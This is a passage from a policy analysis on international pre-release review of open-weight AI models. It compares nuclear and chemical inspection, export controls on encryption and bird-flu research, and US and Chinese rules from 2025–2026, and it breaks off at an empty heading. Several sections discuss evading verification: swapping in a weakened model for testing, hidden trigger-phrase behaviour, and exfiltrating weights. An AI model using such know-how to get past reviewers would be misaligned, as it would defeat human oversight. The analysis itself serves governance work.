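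The timeliness goals don't carry over either. They give other governments a chance to act after material is stolen but before a bomb is finished. An open release leaves hardly any such interval, and even instant detection would not bring back the copies. A review body would therefore have to finish before the release. It could not rely on detecting a problem and reporting it, as the IAEA does.

The rule on early design information fits much better. A developer could tell the review body about a candidate model when planning the training run, months before there is anything to test. The testers could then agree on access, set up hardware and prepare exercises while the model was still training. The reports that the draft treaties already require before large runs would be enough. The tests would take as long as before, but they would start sooner after the model was finished.

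The agency's habit of saying exactly what it does and doesn't know would also be worth copying. The American think tank FDD (2017) pointed out that failure to meet an inspection goal is not in itself evidence that anyone diverted anything. Likewise, a review body should be able to report that it could not complete its tests, without implying that the model is dangerous. If release requires clearance, the developer could not release such a model, so the treaty would have to state what happens next.

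### How existing inspectors protect secrets

Governments that admit foreign inspectors worry about what else they will learn. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement of 1972 therefore limits the agency to the minimum information it needs and forbids it to pass what it learns to other states or companies. Only the agency's board and staff with an official need may see the details. If a design is especially sensitive, a state can ask inspectors to study the documents on its own premises instead of sending the documents to Vienna, as long as they remain available for another look. A text on Iran's safeguards in the collection of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) repeats the duty to take "every precaution" to protect commercial secrets, and adds that inspectors should avoid hampering the country's economic and technological development.

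The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has more detailed rules because its inspectors may enter ordinary chemical factories, and even military sites with no connection to chemical weapons. Any member may request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. The state then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the perimeter, and spends much of that time negotiating with the inspectors over what they will see.

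The convention calls this bargaining managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict some rooms to a single inspector. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so the results don't reveal a commercial recipe. It can also ask inspectors to pick a number of buildings at random instead of inspecting them all. In return, a host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

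Some managed access methods would work for AI. A developer could keep testers away from its unrelated products, and testers could report only whether a model passed a threshold. But managed access works best when the secret is separate from the evidence. Inspectors can test a sample from a reactor vessel while a sheet covers the control panel. A model's weights are both the developer's most valuable secret and the object under test, so hiding them would prevent the deeper tests.

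The START I treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1991, dealt with a problem closer to model evaluation, which is how to let a rival see test results without revealing the design. During a flight test, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration to the ground. These measurements, called telemetry, help the other side work out what the missile can carry. With limited exceptions, START I prohibited each side from encrypting or jamming the signals. Each side also had to hand over recordings after the flight and the information needed to interpret them, but not the missile's engineering drawings. New START, which replaced it in 2011, reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year.

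The equivalent of missile telemetry for a candidate model would be the complete logs of the developer's own evaluations, including every prompt, tool and raw answer, rather than the summary companies usually publish. Outside testers could see from the logs whether the company had tried hard or given up early. They could not see abilities the company never tested, just as telemetry from a flight with one warhead gives an incomplete picture of a missile that could carry ten. Logs of biology tests might also be hazardous themselves. The logs would be useful alongside the review body's own tests but a poor replacement for them.

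### What a developer would need to keep secret

The weights of an open model need protection only until release, unless the model fails the review. Since nobody knows beforehand which models will fail, the review body would have to guard every candidate as if it were going to fail.

Training data and code may stay valuable for years, because a company that gives away its weights may depend commercially on knowing how to train the next model. The IAEA's rule on sensitive designs would suit this material well. Testers could read it at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions.

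Test results are harder to handle. Publishing that a model can carry out a particular kind of attack helps hospitals prepare, but it also shows criminals which model to download. If the body explains why it refused a release, it identifies a company whose servers are worth breaking into. A sensible arrangement would give the developer the full findings, defenders a warning with some of the details, and the public the outcome. The draft treaties keep test details secret by default, and the American order of 2026 has nondisclosure terms, but neither solves the problem that defenders need some of the information before the weights are public.

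Even a launch date can be commercially sensitive. Someone who knows that a cheap and capable open model will appear next Tuesday can bet against the shares of companies that sell access to their own models, and a rival could bring its own launch forward. A review body would know the launch plans of much of the industry, so its staff would need trading restrictions like those at a financial regulator.

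How much of this testers must see depends on the test:

| What the testers want to know | Access they need | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| How the model answers set questions | Queries to the developer's servers | The answers |
| Whether it can complete long tasks with tools | Queries with filters switched off, and a log of every step | An unfiltered model |
| What a downloader could add by fine-tuning | The weights, or a service that trains the model on the testers' data | The weights, or at least how well the model learns |
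| Whether it has hidden behaviour | The weights and the model's internal calculations | Nearly everything about the finished model |
| Whether claims about compute and data filtering are true | Training records, code and samples of data | Secrets that outlast the release |

The third row is essential for an open-weight model, but it doesn't strictly require a copy of the weights. A developer could let testers upload training data, run the fine-tuning on its own machines and let them query the resulting model. The testers would then have to trust the company to run the job honestly. The company would also see their data, which for biology may be the most dangerous material in the exercise, so both sides have something that the other should not see.

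### What secure hardware can guarantee so far

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a technical answer called a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that runs only approved programs and hides its contents from the machine's owner. Nvidia offers a version on its AI chips, called "confidential computing". The developer would load the encrypted weights, the testers would load their encrypted questions, and both would agree on the program that combines them. In principle, neither would see the other's material. The chip can also produce a signed statement of which program and weights it ran, so testers would know they had the right model.

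In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions to be available soon, but warned that existing AI chips may not withstand attack by a well-resourced government. That warning is serious for an international body because the attacker may be the state that hosts the computers, which would have physical access to the chips and plenty of time. They also describe a stronger design, in which a separate secure processor supervises each AI chip inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They estimate that one version could take less than two years to design and test. Engineers could then fit it to existing chips.

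Even with perfect hardware, the testers would still have decisions to make. Both sides have to approve the program, so the developer learns something about the method even if the questions stay hidden. Good testers change their approach after an odd result, and they would need new approval each time. The hardware also would not improve a poorly designed test. Scher and Thiergart say that the science of evaluation is at an early stage, so many important properties might remain impossible to verify even if the security problems were solved.

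They argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For a candidate model this could mean a guarded building with the weights inside and only a slow connection out. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, and the line carries 100 kilobytes a second. Copying the weights out would take:

10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁵ bytes per second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

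The same line could carry more than 20,000 tokens of text a second, enough for a good deal of testing. A thief could compress the weights to half a byte each, but sending them out would still take 58 days, longer than most developers would tolerate for a review. Limiting the line's speed would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk. To prevent that, the body would need searches, seals and cameras, which the IAEA knows more about than any AI company does.

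### Matching the published file to the tested one

The IAEA's glossary lists ways a state might fool inspectors, such as temporarily borrowing material from another site or replacing missing fuel with dummy assemblies. A developer could similarly submit a weakened model for review and publish the strong one. Reviewers could easily catch this in an open release by comparing cryptographic hashes of the reviewed and published files, because everyone receives the published file.

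The developer could hand over the candidate's hash on the first day without revealing anything useful about the weights, since nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. The testers would then confirm that their copy matches the hash. Large models come as dozens of files, so the body would publish a list of hashes, which should also cover the settings and code that come with the weights.

The body could run the developer's compression program on the reviewed file and compare the result with the compressed version that the developer publishes, instead of repeating every test for each compressed version. If the program gives exactly the same output every time, the two should match. If they don't, somebody would have to test the published version separately.

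Customers of a closed model never receive the file, so they would have to rely on secure hardware or repeated inspections to know that the company was still running the model that passed. Publishing the weights makes this check very easy, and also lets outsiders repeat the tests and find the reviewer's mistakes.

A hash is like an inspector's seal on a container. It shows that nobody has changed the contents since they were sealed, but not whether the inspector checked them properly first. A matching hash doesn't show that the tests were any good, that the developer filtered the training data as it claimed, or that the model has no hidden behaviour that a particular phrase would trigger. It also doesn't show whether the company has a stronger, undeclared model. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq and needed access to undeclared sites to deal with it.

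### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024), published in the online magazine Lawfare, describes the limits of the IAEA as a precedent. Wasil thinks inspection is valuable but has doubts about what happens after inspectors find a violation. The IAEA can't punish anyone. It reports to member states and the UN Security Council, and the outcome depends on what the powerful states want.

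Iran is his main case. After whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme, the IAEA found Iran in violation, and Security Council sanctions eventually led to a deal under which Iran accepted extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016, and the United States withdrew two years later.

Events since then have strengthened his point. Iran withdrew permission for several experienced inspectors, and the IAEA's board asked it to reverse the decision (IAEA, 2024). Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then kept inspectors away from the damaged ones. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had not had access to Iran's declared stocks of enriched uranium for more than eight months, and could not give assurances that none had gone elsewhere. By the agency's estimates, highly enriched uranium outside spent fuel can be converted into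 weapon components in days or weeks. Iran had told the agency, according to a later IAEA (2026) report, that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. The agency fell back on satellite images. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, these showed vehicles near a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, but the agency said it could not confirm what was happening at two other sites without access. Iran was still refusing to cooperate at the time of the most recent confidential report covered by Sky News Arabia's *وكالة الطاقة الذرية تدعو إيران للتعاون حول مخزونها النووي*.

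Wasil's other two cases involve the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the convention, but Russia supported Syria and the UN Security Council took no stronger action. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but the OPCW had not officially investigated when Wasil wrote. The convention also lets members request challenge inspections at short notice, but none did in its first 25 years.

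He also points out that governments created the IAEA after atomic bombs had made the danger obvious, while experts still disagreed about the dangers of AI. That objection has probably weakened since September 2026, when 20 countries called for an AI verification body, though the United States opposed the idea.

One reply to critics is that they should judge the IAEA's individual tools rather than the agency as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent for each of 24 tools, without arguing for or against a new agency. The most promising tool is a database that collects news reports, scientific papers and company announcements about nuclear activity twice a day for analysts to check by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without anyone's permission. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by companies as moderately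 feasible. Compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware are rated the least feasible of the three examples discussed in detail, because they need an authority with the power to demand them. The equivalents cover model development and the computers used for it, but release is not a separate category, which again reflects what the IAEA was built to do.

Wasil doesn't expect compliance to last forever, but he thinks an agreement that held for a decade or more could still give researchers more time to work on safety. This argument works for a pause in development but is less reassuring for release review, because a country that leaves the agreement can publish a model the next day, and its earlier years of compliance don't limit the damage.

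A skipped review would be easier to detect than a secret enrichment plant in Iran, because an open release is public and everyone would know about it within hours. The only difficulty would be how to respond. Sanctions on Iran could aim to make it give something up, but sanctions after a release could only discourage the next one. They would also need the Security Council's approval, and the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have vetoes there.

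The nuclear system avoids a confrontation with the United States and China by requiring little of them. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, including these two, accept inspection only under voluntary agreements, which cover selected facilities and let the state withdraw material from inspection. An AI body with the same exemption would have very little authority over the two countries that matter most, and full authority only over countries that produce few advanced models. The chemical convention is the better precedent here because its inspection rules apply to every member, including the great powers.

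## Export licences for published code and research

Export-control offices have had to decide whether somebody may publish something, which nuclear and chemical inspectors have never had to do. An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or technical knowledge may leave a country only with a government licence. Governments designed these rules for things like missile parts and machine tools, which go to a known buyer. Officials then had to decide whether publishing a program or a scientific paper where foreigners can read it counts as exporting it. American officials decided that it did for encryption software in the 1990s, and Dutch officials decided the same about a bird flu paper in 2012. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed treating the publication of large AI models as an export.

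### Encryption source code

Until the end of 1996, the US State Department controlled strong encryption software as a munition. Sending it abroad or posting it on the internet required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in a paper and in source code. The department told him in 1992 that he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of possible American AI rules, recounts his complaint that he could not teach his own method or present it at a conference.

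In 1994 the US State Department allowed the export of the textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which included pages of printed source code, but required a licence for a floppy disk containing the same code. Yet anyone abroad who had the book could type the code into a computer and produce the same disk.

In December 1996 a federal judge ruled that the licensing scheme violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Control of most encryption exports passed to the Commerce Department that month, under rules that still required a licence for posting code online. Bernstein challenged those rules too, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed with him, two to one. The judges limited their ruling to source code, because programmers read it to learn from each other.

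The court then withdrew the panel's decision so that a larger bench could rehear the case. In January 2000, before any rehearing, the Commerce Department changed the rules to let anyone post publicly available source code without a licence, provided they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. Notification thus replaced prior approval, more than seven years after the government told Bernstein to apply for a licence. In 2021 the government also dropped the notification requirement for standard encryption methods. The rehearing never took place, so the case is not binding precedent, as Mark and Scher stress.

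Opponents of controls on open-source technology often cite the history of American encryption controls. The Center for Data Innovation, quoted in CEPA's *Curbing Code*, describes those rules as a cautionary tale. It says they left internet users abroad less secure and hurt American companies, with little evidence that they achieved their aims. Foreign programmers could write good encryption themselves, so the controls mostly affected whose product people used. The same objection applies to a purely American control on open-weight models, since most of the capable ones are Chinese. It applies much less to a treaty that includes China, which is a good argument for making any review international.

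### How officials decide an application

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides most American licence applications for civilian technology with military uses. Within nine days of registering an application, BIS must act on it or refer it to other departments, usually Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If one doesn't answer, BIS may assume it has no objection. When departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that loses can appeal to a more senior committee, then a cabinet-level board and finally the President.

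BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the President within 90 calendar days. The clock stops in several situations, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer questions or checking the foreign customer. Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS had taken 38 days on average to process nearly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023, and had refused about 2% of them. It also reported that thousands of newer applications were stuck, and that an official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The statutory deadline was the same in both periods. The average is also a poor guide to hard cases, such as the first application to publish a very capable model.

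The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case found the 90-day rule inadequate. An application that reached the President could stay there indefinitely, appeals within the department had no firm deadline, and a refused applicant could not seek judicial review. Treaty drafters who want a credible deadline for release review would need to close the same gaps.

Export licensing is also badly suited to publication for a more basic reason. Licensing officers mostly ask who will receive an item, in which country and for what purpose, and they often approve a sale on conditions, such as a ban on resale. When a developer publishes weights, anyone can obtain them, for purposes the officer cannot know. The officer can judge only the weights themselves, which requires a capability evaluation that licensing offices were not set up to do.

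BIS can impose export controls quickly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that BIS regulations let it impose a licence requirement on one company by notifying that company, and that BIS cited this power in the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

### The bird flu papers

In August 2011 two teams submitted papers describing how they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led the team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another, so a version that spread easily between people could have caused a deadly pandemic.

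The US government, which had funded both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to examine the manuscripts. The board advised the authors and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. It could not forbid publication, but the journals delayed it.

| Date | Event |
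|---|---|
| August 2011 | The teams submit their papers |
| 20 December 2011 | The US government announces the board's advice to redact both |
| 16–17 February 2012 | A World Health Organization meeting in Geneva favours publishing both in full, after a delay |
| 30 March 2012 | The board reverses its advice: unanimously for Kawaoka's revised paper, 12 to 6 for Fouchier's |
| 27 April 2012 | The Dutch government grants Fouchier an export licence |
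| 2 May 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper |
| 22 June 2012 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper |

Kawaoka's paper came out 134 days after the board's advice was announced, and Fouchier's came out after 185 days. Ordinary editing and peer review would have taken some of that time.

The plan to redact the papers failed largely because participants at the Geneva meeting found no quick way to distribute the full text. Flu laboratories and health officials needed the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, so somebody had to decide who could have the text and send it to them securely. Özcan and colleagues' proposal to give risky weights only to credentialed researchers would also need a list of approved recipients, and the H5N1 case suggests that a review body should draw it up before the first difficult model arrives.

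The board changed its mind partly because it had new information by March. The researchers had revised their papers, and Fouchier had clarified that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. Board members had also heard more about how the findings could help surveillance. The manuscripts they used for the first decision didn't make the danger clear. It is still debatable whether that decision was a false hold, since six members voted against publishing Fouchier's paper even after the revisions.

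The delay did have some use. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for a year from January 2012, and the US government issued a policy on funding risky biological research the same week the board met. A hold on an open-weight model could likewise give hospitals or software companies time to prepare, even if developers later released it unchanged.

Dutch officials also held that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to an American journal, because European export rules covered know-how for producing dangerous viruses. He objected that his work was basic research, which those rules exempt. He applied under protest in April 2012 and received the licence within days.

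Erasmus then went to court over the principle. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It found that the research had a practical aim and went beyond what others had already published, so the exemptions for basic research and public information did not apply. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence. The question was still open after three years of litigation, and a treaty that relies on courts to interpret a vague exemption may have the same problem.

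### The public-domain exclusion

The exemptions that Fouchier relied on appear in similar words in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 member states agree on lists of weapons and of civilian technology with military uses, which each state applies through its own export law. The Arrangement's general notes exempt from control technology and software "in the public domain", which means anything "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. The notes also exempt basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application.

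The definition is clear about weights that are already on a public website, but less clear about the act of putting them there. It can be read as exempting publication altogether, because the result is public, or as exempting only what was public beforehand, so that the first release still needs a licence. American regulations mostly follow the first reading, and treat information as published even when an author sends a manuscript to a foreign editor intending to make it public. The Dutch government applied the second reading to Fouchier's paper.

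A treaty on release review would have to adopt the second reading explicitly, defining the first publication of covered weights as an export and applying the exclusion only once a release has gone through review. It should also specify what happens to leaked or illegally published weights, since controls on people who download an already public file would be practically impossible to enforce.

The current exclusion for published material makes it legally harder to release a model cautiously than to publish it openly, because the exclusion does not cover material shared under restrictions. Suppose a developer gives a risky model to 200 vetted laboratories and forbids them to pass it on. The weights are not in the public domain, so a state that controls weights could require a licence for every foreign laboratory. If the developer publishes the same weights for everyone, it needs no licence.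 NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes one cautious approach, staged release, in which access widens gradually while the developer watches for harm.

Governments have narrowed an exclusion for a single technology before. In 1998 the Wassenaar members stopped exempting strong encryption under the exclusion for software sold over the counter. They kept the separate public-domain exclusion, but the United States still required licences for public encryption code until 2000. A government can therefore impose stricter controls than the common list does.

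The Wassenaar Arrangement is probably the wrong place for a release rule. It works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a change. China is not a member, although its companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. Each member also makes its own licensing decisions, and the members have no shared laboratory that could test models. A separate treaty would be simpler. Its parties would agree to stop applying the public-domain exclusion to covered weights in their own laws, and could leave the Wassenaar lists otherwise unchanged.

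### Classification 4E091

In January 2025 the Commerce Department made the first American attempt to control model weights specifically. Its AI diffusion rule, which also limited chip exports, added entry 4E091 to the control list. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and required a licence to export them anywhere in the world. It did not cover open-weight models.

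The department said it left them out because the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights currently outweighed the risks, and because the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. Existing law also supported the exclusion. Section 734.7 of the export regulations exempts widely disseminated software and broadly reflects free-speech values, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds the practical reason that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication, though this is not a reason to ignore weights before they are published.

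Open models also helped determine which closed models needed a licence. The rule exempted any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. If open models improved, more closed models would become exempt. This seems sensible, since there is no benefit in restricting exports of a closed model when foreigners can already download an open one that is as capable.

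Drafters also had to decide when a modified open model becomes a new, closed one. Under 4E091, a private model built from open weights came under control if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. The two figures are equal when the total is 10²⁶. Suppose a company starts from an open model that took 10²⁶ operations and adds *x* more:

*x* > 0.25 × (10²⁶ + *x*), so *x* > 3.3 × 10²⁵

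The company could add a third of the original compute before it needed a licence. This threshold would be far too loose for deciding when an updated model should return to a reviewer, because removing refusals or teaching a model to use new tools takes a tiny fraction of that compute. But it shows that regulators can write a definite rule, and a treaty could use the same kind of rule with a much lower threshold.

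CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that the exclusion gave countries that disliked asking Washington for permission a reason to favour open models. If a foreign developer trained an advanced model on hardware subject to American export controls, the weights also came under those controls unless the developer published them.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, BIS began to rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it, as *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts. In 2026, Tech Policy Press described 4E091 as unenforced. As a result, nobody knows how many licences companies would have sought or how BIS would have judged them.

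### China's draft of October 2026

By contrast, on 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. The draft, set out in the commerce ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), excludes technology already made public through open-sourcing or academic papers. This exclusion does not cover future open releases, but a ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that open-sourcing would qualify for "automatic licensing", which would let companies export more or less as soon as they report the export.

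This adopts the second reading of the public-domain exclusion, under which publishing a covered model for the first time is an export that needs a licence, even though the licence is supposed to be automatic. In practice the company would be notifying the ministry, but because the law would require a licence, the ministry could later refuse one. It could turn notification into clearance by making the licences less automatic.

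ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes the draft's three tests for whether a model's core technology needs a licence. Meeting any one is enough: 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or usage. No released Chinese model was near the first threshold, since the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Only four recent models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, had passed the second. The third test is vague because ranking organisations disagree, and a model could qualify by doing well on one narrow measure. The controls cover weights, source code, design details and saved checkpoints.

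Some exports would be illegal, with no licence available. The draft prohibits exporting models trained on "core data", a legal category for the most sensitive Chinese data, according to a November 2026 guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Models trained on "important data", one level down, would need a licence, with exceptions, such as when that data's share is at most 0.1% and certain safeguards are in place. The draft also prohibits exporting AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. This entry might also cover a general model that is good at writing malware, but someone would have to test the model to find out.

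The announcement requires no such test. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register beforehand, giving the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price. Officials could not judge from these details what a model can do. It is also unclear whether the interim duty covers open releases. Companies must register when they license Chinese technology for use abroad, and an open licence arguably does this. ChinaTalk noted that the form has a space for exports without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, and that companies have to judge for themselves.

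The spokesperson also said that selling access to a restricted model through an app or over the internet would not count as exporting the model technology. In its June order against Anthropic, Commerce treated that kind of access as an export. To negotiate a common release rule, the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an export.

By 17 November, the consultation had closed but the revised list was still a draft. ChinaTalk noted that the exclusion for public technology gives companies a reason to rush to release large models before the rules become final. A treaty that exempted models published before its start date would create the same incentive on a much larger scale, so its drafters would probably need an interim rule that applied from the day they announced the text.

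### The free-speech objection

A treaty could require the US government to stop an American company from publishing weights, but American courts might not allow it. A rule that makes people get permission before they speak is a prior restraint, and courts are more hostile to prior restraints than to punishment afterwards. A treaty would not remove this constitutional limit, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids.

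A court would first ask whether publishing weights is speech at all. Mark and Scher think it probably is not. They emphasise the distinction in Bernstein's case between source code, which people read, and object code, the translated version that tells a machine what to do. Weights look more like object code. The Abundance Institute, which NTIA quotes, makes the same comparison but concludes that people who publish weights have a protected interest, because weights communicate information to a computer. NTIA also cites the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who argued in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights. Researchers study weights directly to learn how models work, which gives the free-speech side a better argument than the comparison with object code does, although most people who download weights want to run them.

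If weights count as speech, the outcome depends on the kind of restraint the government imposes. Mark and Scher distinguish a "classic" prior restraint, which suppresses particular content, from an "administrative" one, such as a licensing scheme. To defend a classic restraint, the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The Nixon administration could not show this in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher expect a court to treat a ban on publishing AI research as a classic restraint and a limit on releasing models as an administrative one. On that view, the research bans in the MIRI drafts would be harder to defend in the United States than a release review.

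An administrative restraint can be lawful if the procedure is fair. The Supreme Court set the standard in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. The applicant must get a prompt judicial decision, and the censor must prove that the film is unprotected speech. The encryption rules failed largely because they lacked these safeguards.

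The best reply to the objection is that a release review would regulate what a model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court accepted that computer code was speech. It still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did when someone ran it. Such a rule has to serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not burden much more speech than necessary. A review based on tests of cyberattack and biological weapons skills meets these requirements quite well. It would not meet them if it also checked a model's political answers, which is a problem for any common standard with a government that censors political speech.

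The government would have more trouble proving that a particular refusal was necessary. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. If a Chinese company had already published a model with the same abilities, an American developer would argue that the refusal achieved nothing. A review body would need evidence of what the new model added to those already available, and would have to show it to a judge without making dangerous test details public.

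Vagle therefore seems right to advise building in free-speech protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. In a treaty, this would mean a firm deadline, after which the government must go to court or let the release proceed. Both MIRI drafts would fail this standard if their training rules were applied to releases, because both allow indefinite delay. People who worry about models wrongly passing review would dislike a deadline that favours the developer, though early notice of each candidate model would reduce the risk.

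Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle. Courts are reluctant to find major new powers in old statutes, so Congress would probably have to pass a law before an agency could approve models. They warn that even then, ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for such a fast-changing technology.

### What export controls can still reach

Khawam, writing in September 2026, expects open-weight models to stay widely available whatever the United States does. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks at particular chokepoints. Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* summarises these as the supply of computing power and the services that help users customise models. Controls on the weights themselves face the legal and practical obstacles described above.

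Controls on chips matter more for large models than for small ones. A model with two trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so a user would need 13 of them to load the model, at a cost of about $400,000 at the prices Scher and colleagues used. Governments can track purchases of that size, though they would also have to watch companies that rent out chips. A model with ten billion parameters takes up 5 gigabytes after the same compression and runs on a good laptop, so controls on chips would not stop anyone from using it.

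Customisation services suit export licensing better than publication does. A company that fine-tunes an open model for a foreign client knows who the client is and what the client wants, so a licensing officer can ask the usual questions. The control would cover ambitious projects, such as adapting a model for a foreign army, but not people who only want to remove a model's refusals, because they need no outside help.

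If a review body approved a very large model and later discovered a dangerous ability, governments could still limit some of the damage by using export controls to restrict chips and expert help for the users who worried them most. They could do very little about a small model, so a review body should be more reluctant to approve a small model than a large one with the same dangerous ability.

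## The United States' review of frontier models in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to volunteer their most capable models for government review before release. But by the end of the month the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. In August the White House finished a written framework for such reviews, which it kept secret and which did not cover open-weight models. Treaty designers can measure the delays in this case, but the exemption for open-weight models still needs to be explained.

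### From 90 days to 30

The order grew out of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that a model called Mythos had made a leap in hacking ability. By May the White House had a draft under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 90 days, according to PPC Land, which printed the clause. Gizmodo obtained the draft and reported the same figure, adding that participation was already voluntary. SiliconANGLE (2026) described the period as at least 90 days, but the leaked wording doesn't support that.

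Trump called off the signing of the order on 21 May, a few hours before it was due. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and worried about competition with China, according to CyberScoop. SiliconANGLE repeated a Politico report that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks opposed the draft and OpenAI supported it. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that allowed up to 30 days.

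Developers could refuse under either version, so shortening the window from 90 days to 30 changed little in law. The change probably matters more for what developers are expected to do. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, guidance from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, told companies to plan their launches around the 30-day window. With a 90-day window, the same advice would have meant setting aside three months.

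### When the 30 days start

The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) leaves the main technical decision, which models count as "covered frontier models", to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying and codebreaking. The director would use a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which agencies had 60 days to create, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

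The developer of a covered model could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose these partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure could find weaknesses in their own systems first. The public release would come later, and the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases.

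If a company hands over a model on 1 September and the government uses the full period, partners get the model on 1 October. If they have it to themselves for 13 days, as OpenAI's partners did with GPT-5.6, the public gets it on 14 October, 43 days after the handover. Under the May draft, the same sequence would have taken 103 days. Finding out whether the model is covered could take further time before the handover.

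Summaries of the order often omit the middle stage. The law firm King & Spalding, for example, describes access up to 30 days before public release. Levi and colleagues describe all the stages and warn customers of possible delays.

The partner stage would be awkward for an open release because the developer would have to either host the model for the partners or give them the weights and risk a leak.

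The order also sets no deadline for the government's findings and no consequence if they are bad. Under the order, a developer whose model did alarmingly well on the hacking benchmark could still release it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the testing could fail if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

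Section 3 of the order ends with a clause that officials have relied on ever since, which says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. The clause stops agencies from deriving a licensing power from section 3, but it does not ban licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and gives companies no right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department already had the power to demand export licences, and used it ten days later.

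### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

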